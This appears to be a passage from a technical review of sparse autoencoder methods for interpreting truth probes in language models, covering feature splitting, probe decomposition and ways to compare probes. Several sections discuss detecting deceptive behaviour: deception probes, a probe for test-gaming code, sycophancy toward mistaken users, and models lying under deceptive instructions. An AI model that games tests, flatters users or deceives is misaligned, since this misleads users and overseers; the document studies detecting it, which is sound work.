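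Bussmann and colleagues conclude that splitting and absorption are artefacts of short-sighted training objectives. Their comparison supports this for the number of latents, because the language model and its activations were the same in both cases. The difference between one latent per letter and three must therefore come from the autoencoder.

Finding one general truth latent in a Matryoshka dictionary doesn't establish that the model has one general truth feature. As Shi and colleagues note, nesting imposes a hierarchy in advance, so finding one doesn't show that the model uses it. For first letters, the ablation on "short" is separate evidence that the model has a general feature. Without such evidence, a general truth latent might exist only because small dictionaries need a latent that covers many statements.

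### Feature hedging in small dictionaries

Using a small dictionary to avoid splitting can cause features to merge instead. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, whose work Shi and colleagues summarise, found that a dictionary with fewer latents than there are features tends to combine features that occur together, which they call hedging. The reconstruction error causes hedging, rather than the sparsity penalty, and the effect gets stronger as the dictionary gets smaller.

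The two-feature example shows why. Suppose there is only one latent, and it fires with the same strength whenever the parent is active. If its direction is exactly $f_1$, it misses $f_2$ on 5% of inputs, for an average squared error of 0.05. One in five inputs with the parent also has the child, so the best direction is $f_1 + 0.2 f_2$. The error is then

$$0.20 \times 0.2^2 + 0.05 \times 0.8^2 = 0.04$$

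The latent looks like a parent latent but includes a little of the child. The small dictionaries inside a Matryoshka autoencoder should be under the same pressure, so their general latents may also be slightly mixed.

A truth latent in a small dictionary could likewise combine truth with properties that tend to accompany it, such as familiar wording. Finding a single truth latent there would be weak evidence that the model has a single truth feature, just as finding ten in a large dictionary would be weak evidence that it has ten. Shi and colleagues add that the model itself may merge features that often occur together. In that case the merged latent would accurately reflect the model, even though it doesn't match the separate properties in the text.

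### Comparisons with random baselines

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) give reasons to doubt that split latents must be real because they make sense. The doubt extends even to a latent that seems too specific to be an accident, such as one that fires on true statements about geography. Using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, they compared fully trained autoencoders with ones in which part of the dictionary stayed random. In the "frozen decoder" version, every decoder direction kept its random starting value. In the "soft-frozen" version, each direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The results below are for a Gemma dictionary with 73,728 latents.

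| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| Classifying texts with a single latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

They also had a language model describe what each latent responds to, then use the description to predict when the latent would fire. The predictions were 90% accurate for the fully trained dictionary and 88% for the soft-frozen one. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match a given concept fairly well by chance. A sensible description and a decent classification score are therefore not enough to show that a split latent corresponds to a feature of the model.

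The soft-frozen results are less striking than they seem. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its random starting direction can still have a cosine of up to 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that start. This leaves plenty of room for learning, since a cosine of 0.12 was enough for the "short" latent to carry the S direction. The fully frozen version has no such room, and it did clearly worse at reconstruction and at changing facts. The fully trained dictionaries had a statistically significant advantage in every reconstruction comparison and in about two-thirds of the classification and editing tests.

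Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs, including Matryoshka, recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, although they explained 71% of the variance. The autoencoders found mainly the most common features, so the absence of a latent for true statements about some obscure subject is weak evidence that the model lacks such a feature.

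They didn't measure splitting or absorption. Running the splitting test on a frozen dictionary would be a useful control. If the frozen dictionary also needed several latents per letter, the number needed in a trained dictionary would be less informative.

### What a split latent is evidence of

The best argument for a real hierarchy is that absorption in Chanin and colleagues' experiments required one. Their autoencoder recovered independent features perfectly and left gaps only when one feature usually or always came with another. If this carries over to language models, a gap in a general latent, though itself an artefact, suggests that the model has a general feature and a more specific one that occurs with it.

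The same inference is harder to defend from splitting alone. Makelov and colleagues showed that splitting can lower the loss even for data with only two features and no hierarchy. Shi and colleagues describe another result from Makelov and colleagues, on GPT-2 Small. In sentences with two names, the model tracks which name came first, a property with only two values. The dictionary spread this property over at least ten latents, which fired on small groups of prompts with no obvious meaning. Showing that such latents stand for separate features would require intervening on them and finding that they play different roles in the model. Shi and colleagues did not find a study that does this for the reported split.

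A specific truth latent can also arise without a specific truth feature. Suppose that 25% of inputs are true statements, 20% are about capitals, and the two are independent, so 5% are both. The model has a truth feature $t$ and a topic feature $c$, but no separate feature for true statements about capitals. With one latent for each feature, an average of 0.45 latents are active per input. Adding a third latent with the direction $t + c$, which is active in place of the other two when an input is both, lowers the average to 0.40. The saving is the same as in the nested example, and the new latent would look just like one for "true statement about capitals".

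False statements about capitals could help distinguish the two cases. If the latent combines truth with topic, the activations for those statements should also contain the topic part of its direction. If the model has a separate feature for true statements about capitals, those activations should mostly lack the rest of the latent's direction. This would be a stronger test than reading the texts on which the latent fires, since those texts would be the same in both cases.

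The results are therefore compatible with a small number of truth-like features, however many truth latents a dictionary contains. They are also compatible with a range of features from general to specific, because the objective would hide a general latent whether or not the specific features exist. They are harder to reconcile with the claim that the number of *features* depends on the dictionary, since the number of latents can change while the number of features stays the same, as in the blue-square example.

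### Applying the tests to truth latents

None of these studies measures splitting or absorption in truth latents across dictionary sizes. The absorption rates, including 0.05 and 0.49, were all measured on first letters, so they are not estimates for truth. A word's first letter depends on a single token, while the truth of a statement depends on several words. Researchers also know which words start with each letter, but it is unclear which probe should serve as the reference for truth, because probes for different kinds of truth don't always agree.

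The splitting test would apply to truth-like features with few changes. One could train dictionaries of several sizes on the same layer, with more than one random seed per size, and count how many latents a classifier needs to separate true statements from false ones on a fixed set of topics. Repeating the count with a Matryoshka dictionary and a frozen one would show how much of it comes from the training objective and how much from chance.

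Absorption is harder to measure because the current metric needs a task with a one-token answer. Chanin and colleagues suggest, but did not use, an alternative that doesn't require ablation. For an activation vector $x$ and a probe direction $w$, they would compute the share of the probe's reading that comes from latent $l$:

$$\frac{z_l\,(d_l \cdot w)}{x \cdot w}$$

where $z_l$ is the latent's value and $d_l$ its decoder direction. If the general truth latent is silent on "Paris is the capital of France" and a latent for capitals supplies most of the reading, this would suggest absorption. It wouldn't show that the model uses the direction, which is what the ablation on "short" established.

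If splitting has left no general latent, the decoder directions could provide further evidence. Suppose that each topic latent has the direction $t + s_i$, where $t$ is a general truth feature and $s_i$ is specific to the topic. If all these parts are equally long and at right angles, any two topic latents have a cosine similarity of 0.5. If the model has only separate truth features for each topic, the similarity should be near zero. Latents for *false* statements on the same topics would be needed for comparison, because the topic latents might also share a direction unrelated to truth, such as one for short factual sentences.

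## Decomposing a truth probe into dictionary features

The number of truth latents is weak evidence about the model, but the latents that a particular truth probe depends on might still show whether the probe tracks truth or something that usually accompanies truth. The probe's direction is a list of thousands of weights that nobody can read, while many latents have a recognisable subject, such as French cities or the ends of sentences.

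Let $z_i(x)$ be the value of latent $i$ on the activation vector $x$, $d_i$ its decoder direction, $b^{\text{dec}}$ the decoder's constant vector, or bias, and $e(x) = x - \hat{x}$ the error of the reconstruction. A probe with weights $w$ and constant $b$ then has the score

$$w^\top x + b = \sum_i z_i(x)\,(w^\top d_i) + w^\top b^{\text{dec}} + w^\top e(x) + b$$

This decomposition is exact for any dictionary, however poor, because the error term contains whatever the latents miss. The decoder-bias term is the same for every statement, so it can't help separate true statements from false ones. The error term varies between statements and can be large.

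In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a probe's score came from the dictionary's reconstruction of the activations and how much from the reconstruction error. The probe, on the model Qwen3-8B, detects code written to pass the visible tests without solving the problem. Its score without the constant was 3.84, of which the reconstruction supplied 1.00 and the error 2.84, or 74%. Removing the latents most aligned with the probe flipped about a third of its predictions when it was applied to the reconstruction, but almost none when it was applied to the real activations.

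The error also depends on the layer. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) replaced a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. In Llama 3 8B the reconstruction worked better in later layers, while in GPT-2 Small the layer mattered much less. Anyone who decomposes a probe should therefore measure the error term for that probe and layer.

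### Four procedures

The simplest procedure is to take the dot product of the probe with each decoder direction:

$$c_i = w^\top d_i$$

This dot-product score is the change in the probe's score when latent $i$'s value rises by one and everything else stays the same. It is computed without any text, so it doesn't reflect how often the latent fires. A latent with a very high dot-product score contributes nothing to the probe's score if it never fires on any of the statements.

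The activation-weighted score takes this into account:

$$a_i(x) = z_i(x)\,(w^\top d_i)$$

These are the terms of the exact formula. To see which latents help the probe separate true from false statements, one can average over each group and subtract:

$$\Delta a_i = \big(\bar{z}_i^{\,\text{true}} - \bar{z}_i^{\,\text{false}}\big)\,(w^\top d_i)$$

The constants cancel, so the $\Delta a_i$ and the corresponding difference in the error term sum to the gap between the probe's average scores for the two groups.

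A sparse rebuild tries to reproduce the probe's direction itself from a few decoder directions. It looks for coefficients $\alpha_i$ that minimise

$$\Big\lVert w - \sum_i \alpha_i d_i \Big\rVert^2$$

with at most $k$ of them different from zero. The coefficients need to be signed, because a latent that fires on false statements should count against truth.

The last procedure sets the original probe aside and trains a new one on the latents' values:

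$$p(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i v_i\, z_i(x) + b'\Big)$$

A penalty on the sum of the $|v_i|$ makes most of the weights zero. The resulting latent probe shows which latents are enough to predict the labels. It can't show what the original probe reads, because it is fitted without using the original probe.

Dot-product scores, rebuild coefficients and activation-weighted scores can differ for the same probe. Suppose a probe has direction $(1, 0)$, latent A has the same direction, and latent B has direction $(0.8, 0.6)$. On some statement, A is inactive and B has the value 5.

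| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Dot-product score | 1 | 0.8 |
| Coefficient in the sparse rebuild | 1 | 0 |
| Activation-weighted score on this statement | 0 | 4 |

The reconstruction omits B, even though B supplies the probe's entire score on this statement. Absorption would produce this pattern if A were a general truth latent and B were a more specific one that fires instead of A.

It is tempting to read the dot products as a recipe, with one part A and 0.8 parts B. But that mixture is $(1.64, 0.48)$, which isn't the probe's direction. B has a high dot product only because it overlaps with A. In general, if $w = \sum_j \alpha_j d_j$, then

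$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(d_j^\top d_i)$$

so each latent's score includes a share of the coefficient of every latent that it overlaps with. Scores and coefficients are sure to match only if all the directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. That is impossible when a dictionary has more latents than the activations have dimensions, as dictionaries usually do.

Another weakness of the coefficients is that they depend on the grain of the dictionary. Suppose the probe's direction is a general truth direction $t$. If the dictionary has a latent for $t$, the rebuild uses only that latent. If splitting has replaced it with ten topic latents, their directions might be $(t + s_i)/\sqrt{2}$, where $t$ and the $s_i$ are unit vectors at right angles to one another. The best rebuild then uses all ten, each with a coefficient of about 0.13, and captures 91% of the probe's squared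 length. With a limit of three latents, it captures only 75%. The probe is the same with both dictionaries, so the number of latents in a rebuild isn't the number of features the probe reads.

### Passing a direction through the encoder

*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows why a steering vector can't be decomposed simply by feeding it to an autoencoder's encoder, the part that turns activation vectors into latents. Feeding a truth probe's direction to the encoder is a closely related shortcut. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Mayne and colleagues built theirs from pairs of answers to the same question, one of which showed the behaviour, by averaging the difference between the two answers' activations.

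Their main example was corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction, in the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. They passed the steering vector through the encoder of a dictionary with 16,384 latents, then did the same with a vector of zeros. Four of the five most active latents were the same for both vectors, with nearly the same values, even though a vector of zeros contains no information and a correct decomposition of it would have no active latents.

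| Latent | Steering vector | Vector of zeros |
|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Steering vectors are much shorter than real activation vectors, so the encoder's bias largely determines the decomposition. Mayne and colleagues tested steering vectors for seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, and latents 4888 and 15603 ranked first and second for all seven.

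Making the vector longer doesn't fix this. Activations contain a large component that is present whatever the text, and the encoder's constants offset it. A steering vector is a difference between two activations, so this component cancels out, and the constants push latents up with nothing to balance them.

A second problem is that latents can't have negative values. Of the latents that fired on either kind of corrigibility prompt, 51.2% were more active on the negative prompts, whose answers did not show corrigibility. The steering vector should reduce the activation of these latents, but the encoder can only return zero for them, so they look irrelevant.

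Negative components in a steering vector can also make an unrelated latent look relevant. Latent 14004 fired strongly on the negative prompts and not on the positive ones, so the steering vector points away from its direction. Latent 3517 rarely fired on either kind of prompt, but its direction is nearly opposite to that of 14004, with a cosine similarity of −0.82. The steering vector therefore points toward 3517, and the encoder activated it.

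Mayne and colleagues studied steering vectors, not probes, so applying their results to a truth probe is an inference, though a fairly safe one. One common truth probe is the difference between the average activations of true and false statements, and they made their steering vectors in almost exactly the same way. For a probe trained by logistic regression, the length of the weight vector depends on the training penalty. Doubling all the weights and the constant wouldn't change how the probe classifies any statement, but it could change which latents the encoder activates. A truth probe also needs negative coefficients if some latents fire mainly on false statements.

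A sparse rebuild avoids the encoder's constants and allows negative coefficients, but it leaves a choice between "less of 14004" and "more of 3517", which are nearly the same direction. Mayne and colleagues argue that both readings could be valid and that the right one may depend on the activations to which the vector is added. They suggest running the encoder on the real activations for both kinds of answer and subtracting the resulting latent values, but leave this for later work. Doing the same for a probe gives the activation-weighted difference $\Delta a_i$. Latent 3517 would then score near zero because it rarely fires, even though its dot product is large.

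### Probes trained on latents

A latent probe also avoids these problems, since the encoder receives only real activations. The best evidence on how well such probes work comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They tested the probes, mainly on Gemma 2 9B, with 113 classification tasks, including one on whether the answer to a science question is correct. For each task, they chose the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic-regression probe on them.

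They tested whether latent probes help someone who already has ordinary probes. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data and measured its score on new data. Adding latent probes to the options slightly lowered the average score. Latent probes also didn't help when there were few training examples or the classes were unbalanced. Compared directly with logistic regression, they showed no benefit when some labels were wrong, and they often did worse on altered text, such as translations.

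Dictionary size made little difference to these probes, across dictionaries of about 16,000 to about a million latents. Dictionaries with more latents active at once gave better probes. Truth latents could still split as dictionaries grow without hurting the probes much, because a probe with 128 latents can add up ten specific latents about as easily as it can use one general latent.

In one of their failures, a latent that seemed to detect the phrase "living room" had an AUROC of 0.99 on English text but 0.64 after translation into French, and it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. Someone who saw this latent in a probe's decomposition might conclude that the probe tracks living rooms, when the latent tracks something closer to an English phrase. A latent described as "true statements" could have similar gaps.

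Latents helped Kantamneni and colleagues find faults in their datasets. One of the best latents for distinguishing ChatGPT's texts from human ones fired mostly on punctuation, and they found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop. But an ordinary probe could have revealed the same fault, because it was also most active on punctuation when run on other text.

The other case may matter more for truth, because people can't always label statements correctly. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On those sentences, a single latent matched the majority vote more often than an ordinary probe did, although their overall accuracy was about the same. This may be because Kantamneni and colleagues used the labels only to select the latent, so wrong labels couldn't change its direction.

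*Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) compared deception probes trained on activations with probes trained on dictionary latents, using the same layer of Gemma 2 27B and a dictionary of 131,072 latents. The probes were trained on several types of lies and tested on four other kinds of deception. Logistic-regression probes scored 0.67, 0.51, 0.48 and 0.35 AUROC on the activations, and 0.67, 0.46, 0.48 and 0.31 on the latents. Both scores are close to chance (0.5) on the second and third kinds of deception, so their similarity there means little.

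Probes trained and tested on the same kind of deception are a better comparison. They use activations recorded after a follow-up question about whether the last answer was deceptive. They scored 0.92, 0.77, 0.61 and 0.79 on the activations and 0.92, 0.78, 0.61 and 0.76 on the latents, so the dictionary seems to preserve most of the information the probes use. Moustafa and colleagues didn't test whether the small differences are statistically significant.

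Shiromani, Chaudhury and Kunda (2026), in *The Hypocrisy Gap*, trained latent probes on truth itself. They asked three small models whether a claim was factually correct and trained a sparse probe to separate true from false claims. They then told the model that the user believed a wrong answer and asked it to explain its reasoning and say whether the user was right. The "hypocrisy gap" is

$$H = T - F$$

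where $T$ is the probe's score for the true claim under the neutral question and $F$ is its score for the explanation, averaged over all the tokens. Both are on a standardised scale. A large gap is supposed to mean that the model recognises the truth but gives an explanation that departs from it.

The gap predicted agreement with the mistaken user with an AUROC of 0.73 for Gemma 2 2B, 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.55 for Qwen3 1.7B. A baseline using the probabilities that the model gave to the two verdicts before its explanation scored between 0.42 and 0.50. The gap was not compared with an ordinary probe on the activations, so it is unclear whether the latents helped.

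The results also don't show that the gap itself is useful. For Gemma, the explanation score $F$ alone had an AUROC of 0.24, so low values predicted agreement with an AUROC of 0.76, slightly better than the gap. Reversing $F$ for Llama gives 0.64, which is also slightly better than the gap. The probe's scores did contain some information about which explanations side with a mistaken user, but also using the score for the neutral question did not improve the prediction in these two models.

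Results varied greatly with the dictionary. Scores on the same benchmark fell to about 0.53 when Shiromani and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the sycophancy task, and rose to 0.96 and 0.94 when they adapted existing dictionaries for two other models to the task. The adaptation objective, as printed, minimises the dot product between the latents for the neutral question and those for the explanation. This pushes the two sets of latents apart, so part of the gap may come from the adaptation rather than from the model.

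### Removing the latents behind a truth probe

A latent can predict truth without affecting the model's answers. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (Long, Fu and colleagues, 2025) provides a setting for testing this. They asked models to judge factual statements as "True" or "False", with an instruction to be truthful, an instruction to be deceptive, or neither. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the deceptive instruction lowered accuracy from 98% to 16% on plain statements and from 95% to 44% on negated ones.

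Linear probes could predict the model's answer under all three conditions. In Llama 3.1 8B, the deceptive instruction changed the average latent values much more than the neutral prompt did, especially around layers 10 to 16. Long and colleagues found a few latents that were active almost exclusively under one kind of instruction. But they ran no interventions, so these latents could reflect the instruction without influencing the answer.

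Tiwari and colleagues added the interventions in their September 2026 preprint. They used the same Gemma model under the deceptive instruction, with plain and negated statements on six topics. As their probe, they fitted the general truth direction of Bürger and colleagues at layer 20 on the last token before the answer, where it separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The dictionary had 16,384 latents, and its reconstructions had an average cosine similarity of 0.89 to the real activations. This figure is for the whole vector, so it doesn't show how much of the probe's score was in the error term.

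They ranked the latents in two ways. One ranking used the size of the dot-product score. The other used the average size of the gradient

$$\left|\frac{\partial M}{\partial z_i}\right|, \qquad M = \text{logit}(\text{True}) - \text{logit}(\text{False})$$

where a logit is the model's raw score for a word before conversion into a probability. The gradient measures how strongly a tiny change in a latent's value would tilt the answer.

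The two rankings overlapped little, though far more than expected by chance. They shared 2 of their top 16 latents, 7 of their top 50, 12 of their top 100, and 22 of their top 200. Chance would give about 2 shared latents in the top 200. Over the whole dictionary, the correlation between the rankings was only 0.10.

To see which latents matter, Tiwari and colleagues subtracted a chosen set's contributions $z_i d_i$ from the activations and let the model continue. They counted an answer as flipped if $M$ changed sign. They tested the two top-ranked sets, a "shared" set of latents ranked high on both lists, and a set found by a learned mask. The mask gives each latent a weight between 0 and 1, trained so that a few latents' activation-weighted scores reproduce the probe's score. Every set in the table has 16 latents.

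| Latents removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Shared | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest dot products | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Highest gradients | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the flips weren't a side effect of broken output. Removing the entire truth direction from the activations flipped 18.1% of the answers, so the direction does influence the model in this setting, despite the paper's title. But dot products alone fail to identify the latents responsible.

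The learned mask is the most useful result for decomposing a probe. It uses only the probe and the latents' values, not the model's answers, yet removing its 16 latents flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole direction. Only 3 of them were among the 16 latents with the highest dot products, as one would expect if many latents that are well aligned with the probe seldom fire strongly.

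The results for the shared set are harder to interpret. Tiwari and colleagues conclude that it contains about two-thirds of the truth direction's effect, because removing the set flipped 12.1% of the answers and removing the direction flipped 18.1%. But the two removals may have flipped different answers. Removing the shared latents also shifted the probe's score by only 5%, whereas removing the truth direction eliminates everything the probe measures. And removing a larger set of 54 shared latents flipped 27% of the answers, more than removing the direction itself. Much of the shared latents' effect therefore probably comes from parts of their directions that are unrelated to the probe.

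Removing an equal number of "probe-only" latents, which rank high on dot products but not on gradients, flipped about 6% of the answers. The order was the same in five repetitions with different samples. The gap was smaller when Tiwari and colleagues ranked the latents on half of the statements and tested their removal on the other half, with the shared set flipping 12.2% of the answers and the probe-only set 8.5%.

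Removing the shared latents made the model answer "False" more often but did not make its answers more honest. On 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. Accuracy, which was already only 40% because of the deceptive instruction, fell to 33%.

This imbalance arises partly because the model answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements before the intervention, which left few "False" answers to flip. The intervention flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones, a smaller imbalance than in the raw counts of 86 and 4.

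Tiwari and colleagues say the remaining difference arises because the ablation removes evidence for "True" that the shared latents provide. But in a model that follows an instruction to deceive, evidence that a statement is true should favour the answer "False". The latents may instead favour the word "True" as an answer, whatever the statement. Running the same test under the truthful instruction, or with other answer words, would help distinguish these explanations.

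The effect also varied by topic. In a sample with equal numbers from each dataset, removing the shared latents flipped 24% of the answers on Spanish-English translations and none on animal classification. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the model was too confident about some topics for a small change to reverse its answer. Different latents may also matter for different topics, and flip rates alone can't distinguish these explanations.

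### How the list changes with the probe's training

Tiwari and colleagues left out logistic-regression probes because the probes' lists of top latents were unstable. They trained the same probe without regularisation (the usual penalty on large weights) and with three strengths of it, and accuracy on the training data stayed between 98% and 100%. They then compared the 30 top latents of each regularised probe with those of the unregularised one, using the Jaccard index, which is the number of latents on both lists divided by the number on at least one. The last column converts the index into a number of shared latents.

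| Penalty | Jaccard index | Shared latents out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Weak ($C = 1$) | 0.62 | 23 |
| Medium ($C = 0.1$) | 0.43 | 18 |
| Strong ($C = 0.01$) | 0.07 | 4 |

Probes that classify the training statements almost equally well can therefore have almost entirely different lists of dictionary features. The published details leave some doubt about which list would be right for the original probe, because Long and colleagues report using $C = 1$ for their logistic regression, but Tiwari and colleagues found no regularization penalty in the released code.

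Emneby and colleagues showed that an unpenalised probe can put large weights on low-variance directions, which is a likely reason for the instability. These weights change the dot products but have little effect on the probe's scores. Activation-weighted scores might be more stable, because a latent's contribution depends on how much its value changes between statements. Comparing the lists by both measures would easily test this, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't do so.

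Their general truth direction comes from a regression with no penalty to choose, so it gives a single list of features. The analysis is therefore repeatable, but the list may not be correct, since another reasonable way of fitting a truth direction could produce a different list.

### Could causal use fix the grain?

Tiwari and colleagues used only one dictionary size, so their experiment doesn't test how the decomposition depends on grain. They compared sets of 16 latents, but that number isn't an estimate of how many truth latents the model uses. A larger test could use the existing dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million latents that Kantamneni and colleagues used at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the base version of the model Tiwari and colleagues studied. If truth latents split as the dictionary grows, removing 16 of them should flip fewer answers, because each would cover fewer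 statements.

One could also try to choose the grain by how the model uses the latents, counting two latents as one feature if they play the same role in producing its answers. This would give a reason, independent of dictionary size, to prefer one count over another.

Removing whole latents is not enough to apply this rule. A latent for true statements about geography is inactive on arithmetic, so removing it can change only answers about geography. This would happen whether the model has one truth feature or a separate one for each topic, so the ablation would only reproduce the dictionary's existing divisions.

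A better test would divide each latent's direction into two parts. If $t$ is a general truth direction of length one, then

$$d_i = (d_i^\top t)\,t + r_i$$

where $r_i$ is whatever remains. One could then remove each part separately on the statements where the latent fires. If only the part along $t$ affects the answers, and this holds for every topic latent, they all act through the same direction and should count as one feature. If the remainders also affect whether the model answers "True" or "False", there is a case for separate features. Chanin and colleagues did something similar when they removed the S direction from the "short" latent and its effect disappeared.

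Even this test would need controls, because the remainder for geography could change the answer by carrying information about the topic, without representing truth about geography. Another check would be to add the geography latent's direction to statements about arithmetic. If this made the model more likely to accept them, the latent would contain something the model also uses outside geography.

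The effects of latents also aren't additive. In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, the share of flipped answers peaked at 31% with 96 shared latents removed, then fell to 10% with 126 removed, because the lower-ranked latents pushed the answer in the opposite direction. So one can't count truth features by removing latents until the effect peaks, because the peak depends on the order of removal.

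The result would also depend on which behaviour the researchers measure. Two latents could have the same effect on a one-word verdict but different effects on the explanation that follows, so they would count as one feature if the researchers measured the verdict and two if they measured the explanation. Counting features by causal use could replace the choice of dictionary size with a choice of behaviours, which is easier to justify for a particular purpose but still doesn't give a single number. It might also favour a finer grain than probe accuracy does, since Ying and colleagues found that most of the specific truth directions steered the model better than the general one.

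## Deciding whether two probes track the same feature

Two truth probes trained on different data almost never have identical directions, so counting truth-like features requires a rule for when two probes track the same one. Researchers have compared probes by the units they use, the angle between their directions, their results on each other's data, and their effects on the model. These comparisons can give different answers for the same pair of probes, even when we know exactly what the model represents.

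### A worked example

Suppose a model has a truth feature with direction $t$ and two topic features, $g$ for geography and $s$ for science. The three directions have length one and are at right angles to each other. Two researchers train truth probes on different statements, and each probe picks up part of a topic:

$$A = \frac{t + g}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad B = \frac{t + s}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Such mixtures are plausible. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that simple factual probes often overfit to a topic such as geography, so it trains its probes on data balanced across three unrelated sets of statements.

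Let truth have the value $+1$ for true statements and $-1$ for false ones, and let each topic feature be $+0.5$ or $-0.5$, independently and with equal probability. The table gives the scores for true statements. For false statements the scores have the opposite signs.

| $g$ | $s$ | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.5 | 1.06 | 1.06 |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | 1.06 | 0.35 |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | 0.35 | 1.06 |
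| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The topics change the size of a score but never its sign, so both probes label every statement correctly. Here is how the usual comparisons come out:

| Comparison | Result | What it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Support overlap, dictionary with $t$, $g$ and $s$ | 1/3 | Do the two directions use the same latents? |
| Support overlap, larger dictionary | 0 | The same, with more latents to choose from |
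| Plain cosine | 0.5 | Do the directions align, if every dimension counts equally? |
| Mahalanobis cosine | 0.8 | Do the scores rise and fall together on these statements? |
| Label agreement | 100% | Do the probes give the same verdicts on these statements? |

With the small dictionary, probe A uses latents $t$ and $g$ while probe B uses $t$ and $s$, so they share one of three latents. The larger dictionary adds one latent that points exactly along A and another that points exactly along B. The sparsest reconstruction of each probe then uses only its matching latent, so the two probes share none.

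The Mahalanobis cosine weights directions by how much the activations vary along them. Only $t$ contributes to both scores, so their covariance is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.5$. Each score has variance $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 0.25) = 0.625$, so the cosine is $0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8$.

These numbers are all correct. Both probes track the same truth feature, but each also tracks a topic that the other doesn't. Whichever comparison one uses, a yes or no to "is it the same feature?" leaves out either what the probes share or how they differ.

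### What each comparison misses

Support overlap ignores how much each latent contributes. If the probes were $0.99t + 0.14g$ and $0.99t + 0.14s$, their cosine would be 0.98, but their overlap would still be 1/3. Support overlap also ignores signs. In a dictionary with one latent for the general truth direction and one for the polarity-sensitive direction, probes trained on affirmative and on negated statements would have an overlap of 1, even though they can be at right angles.

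The plain cosine between two probes is easy to compute and needs no test statements, but it can miss large differences in how the probes behave. Ying and colleagues found near-zero cosines both for probes that transfer almost perfectly and for probes that transfer poorly, such as when a probe trained on sycophantic lying is tested on definitional statements (0.60 AUROC).

The Mahalanobis cosine and label agreement both depend on the choice of statements. If the topic features were $+2$ or $-2$ instead, the probe directions would stay the same, but the topic would determine the sign of every score. Each probe would be right half the time, the two would agree on half of the statements, and the Mahalanobis cosine would fall to 0.2.

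Real activations may be closer to this case than to the original one. When Azizian and colleagues plotted activations from their seven datasets in two dimensions, most datasets formed separate clusters, and the difference between correct and incorrect answers was secondary. Such plots don't preserve distances reliably, so this is only suggestive. Still, it means two probes' agreement on one dataset is weak evidence that they agree on another.

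These two measures can also give different results. On a set containing only true statements, $t$ doesn't vary, so the Mahalanobis cosine of A and B is zero, even though both probes label every statement as true.

Two probes can track the same feature even if they disagree on every statement. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) point out in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that a classifier and its exact opposite rely on the same properties of the input. For example, a CCS probe with the wrong sign is the opposite of the same probe with the right sign. If half of the statements are true, agreement of about 50%, not zero, suggests that the features are unrelated.

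One could instead add each probe's direction to the activations and compare the effects on the model's answer. A and B both push along $t$, so their effects would be the same if the answer depended only on $t$, but would differ if geography also affected it.

The result of this comparison also depends on which questions are used. When Ying and colleagues shifted activations along their general and specific truth directions, neither shift had much effect on questions where the model had initially favoured the wrong answer. On the 10% of questions where the model was most confident of the right answer, the specific directions increased the right answer's log-probability lead over the wrong answer by about 0.10, while the general direction reduced it by about 0.11. Someone who tested only the first group of questions might have concluded that the directions were interchangeable.

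Someone who wants to flag false statements would naturally check whether the two probes give the same labels to the statements of interest. If the goal is to control the model, one should compare the effects of interventions based on each probe. But counting features requires knowing what the probes have in common inside the model, which neither test shows. Support overlap is meant to help with this.

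### Overlap at several dictionary sizes

A single overlap figure is close to useless for this purpose, because the same two probes can have almost any overlap. Adding a very small dictionary to the example, with a latent for $t$ and nothing else, gives the full range:

| Latents in the dictionary | A uses | B uses | Overlap | Squared length captured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | $t$ | $t$ | 1 | 50% |
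| $t$, $g$, $s$ | $t$, $g$ | $t$, $s$ | 1/3 | 100% |
| $t$, $g$, $s$, A, B | A | B | 0 | 100% |

The overlap of 1 is misleading because the dictionary misses half of each probe, as the last column shows. The overlap of 0 is also misleading, because two probes with nothing in common, such as $g$ and $s$ themselves, would have the same overlap in the largest dictionary.

Pooling related latents separates these cases. The latent along A is a sum of $t$ and $g$, and the latent along B is a sum of $t$ and $s$. If we replace each latent with its parts, as a meta-SAE is meant to do for real dictionaries, the overlap between A and B returns to 1/3, while the overlap between $g$ and $s$ stays at 0.

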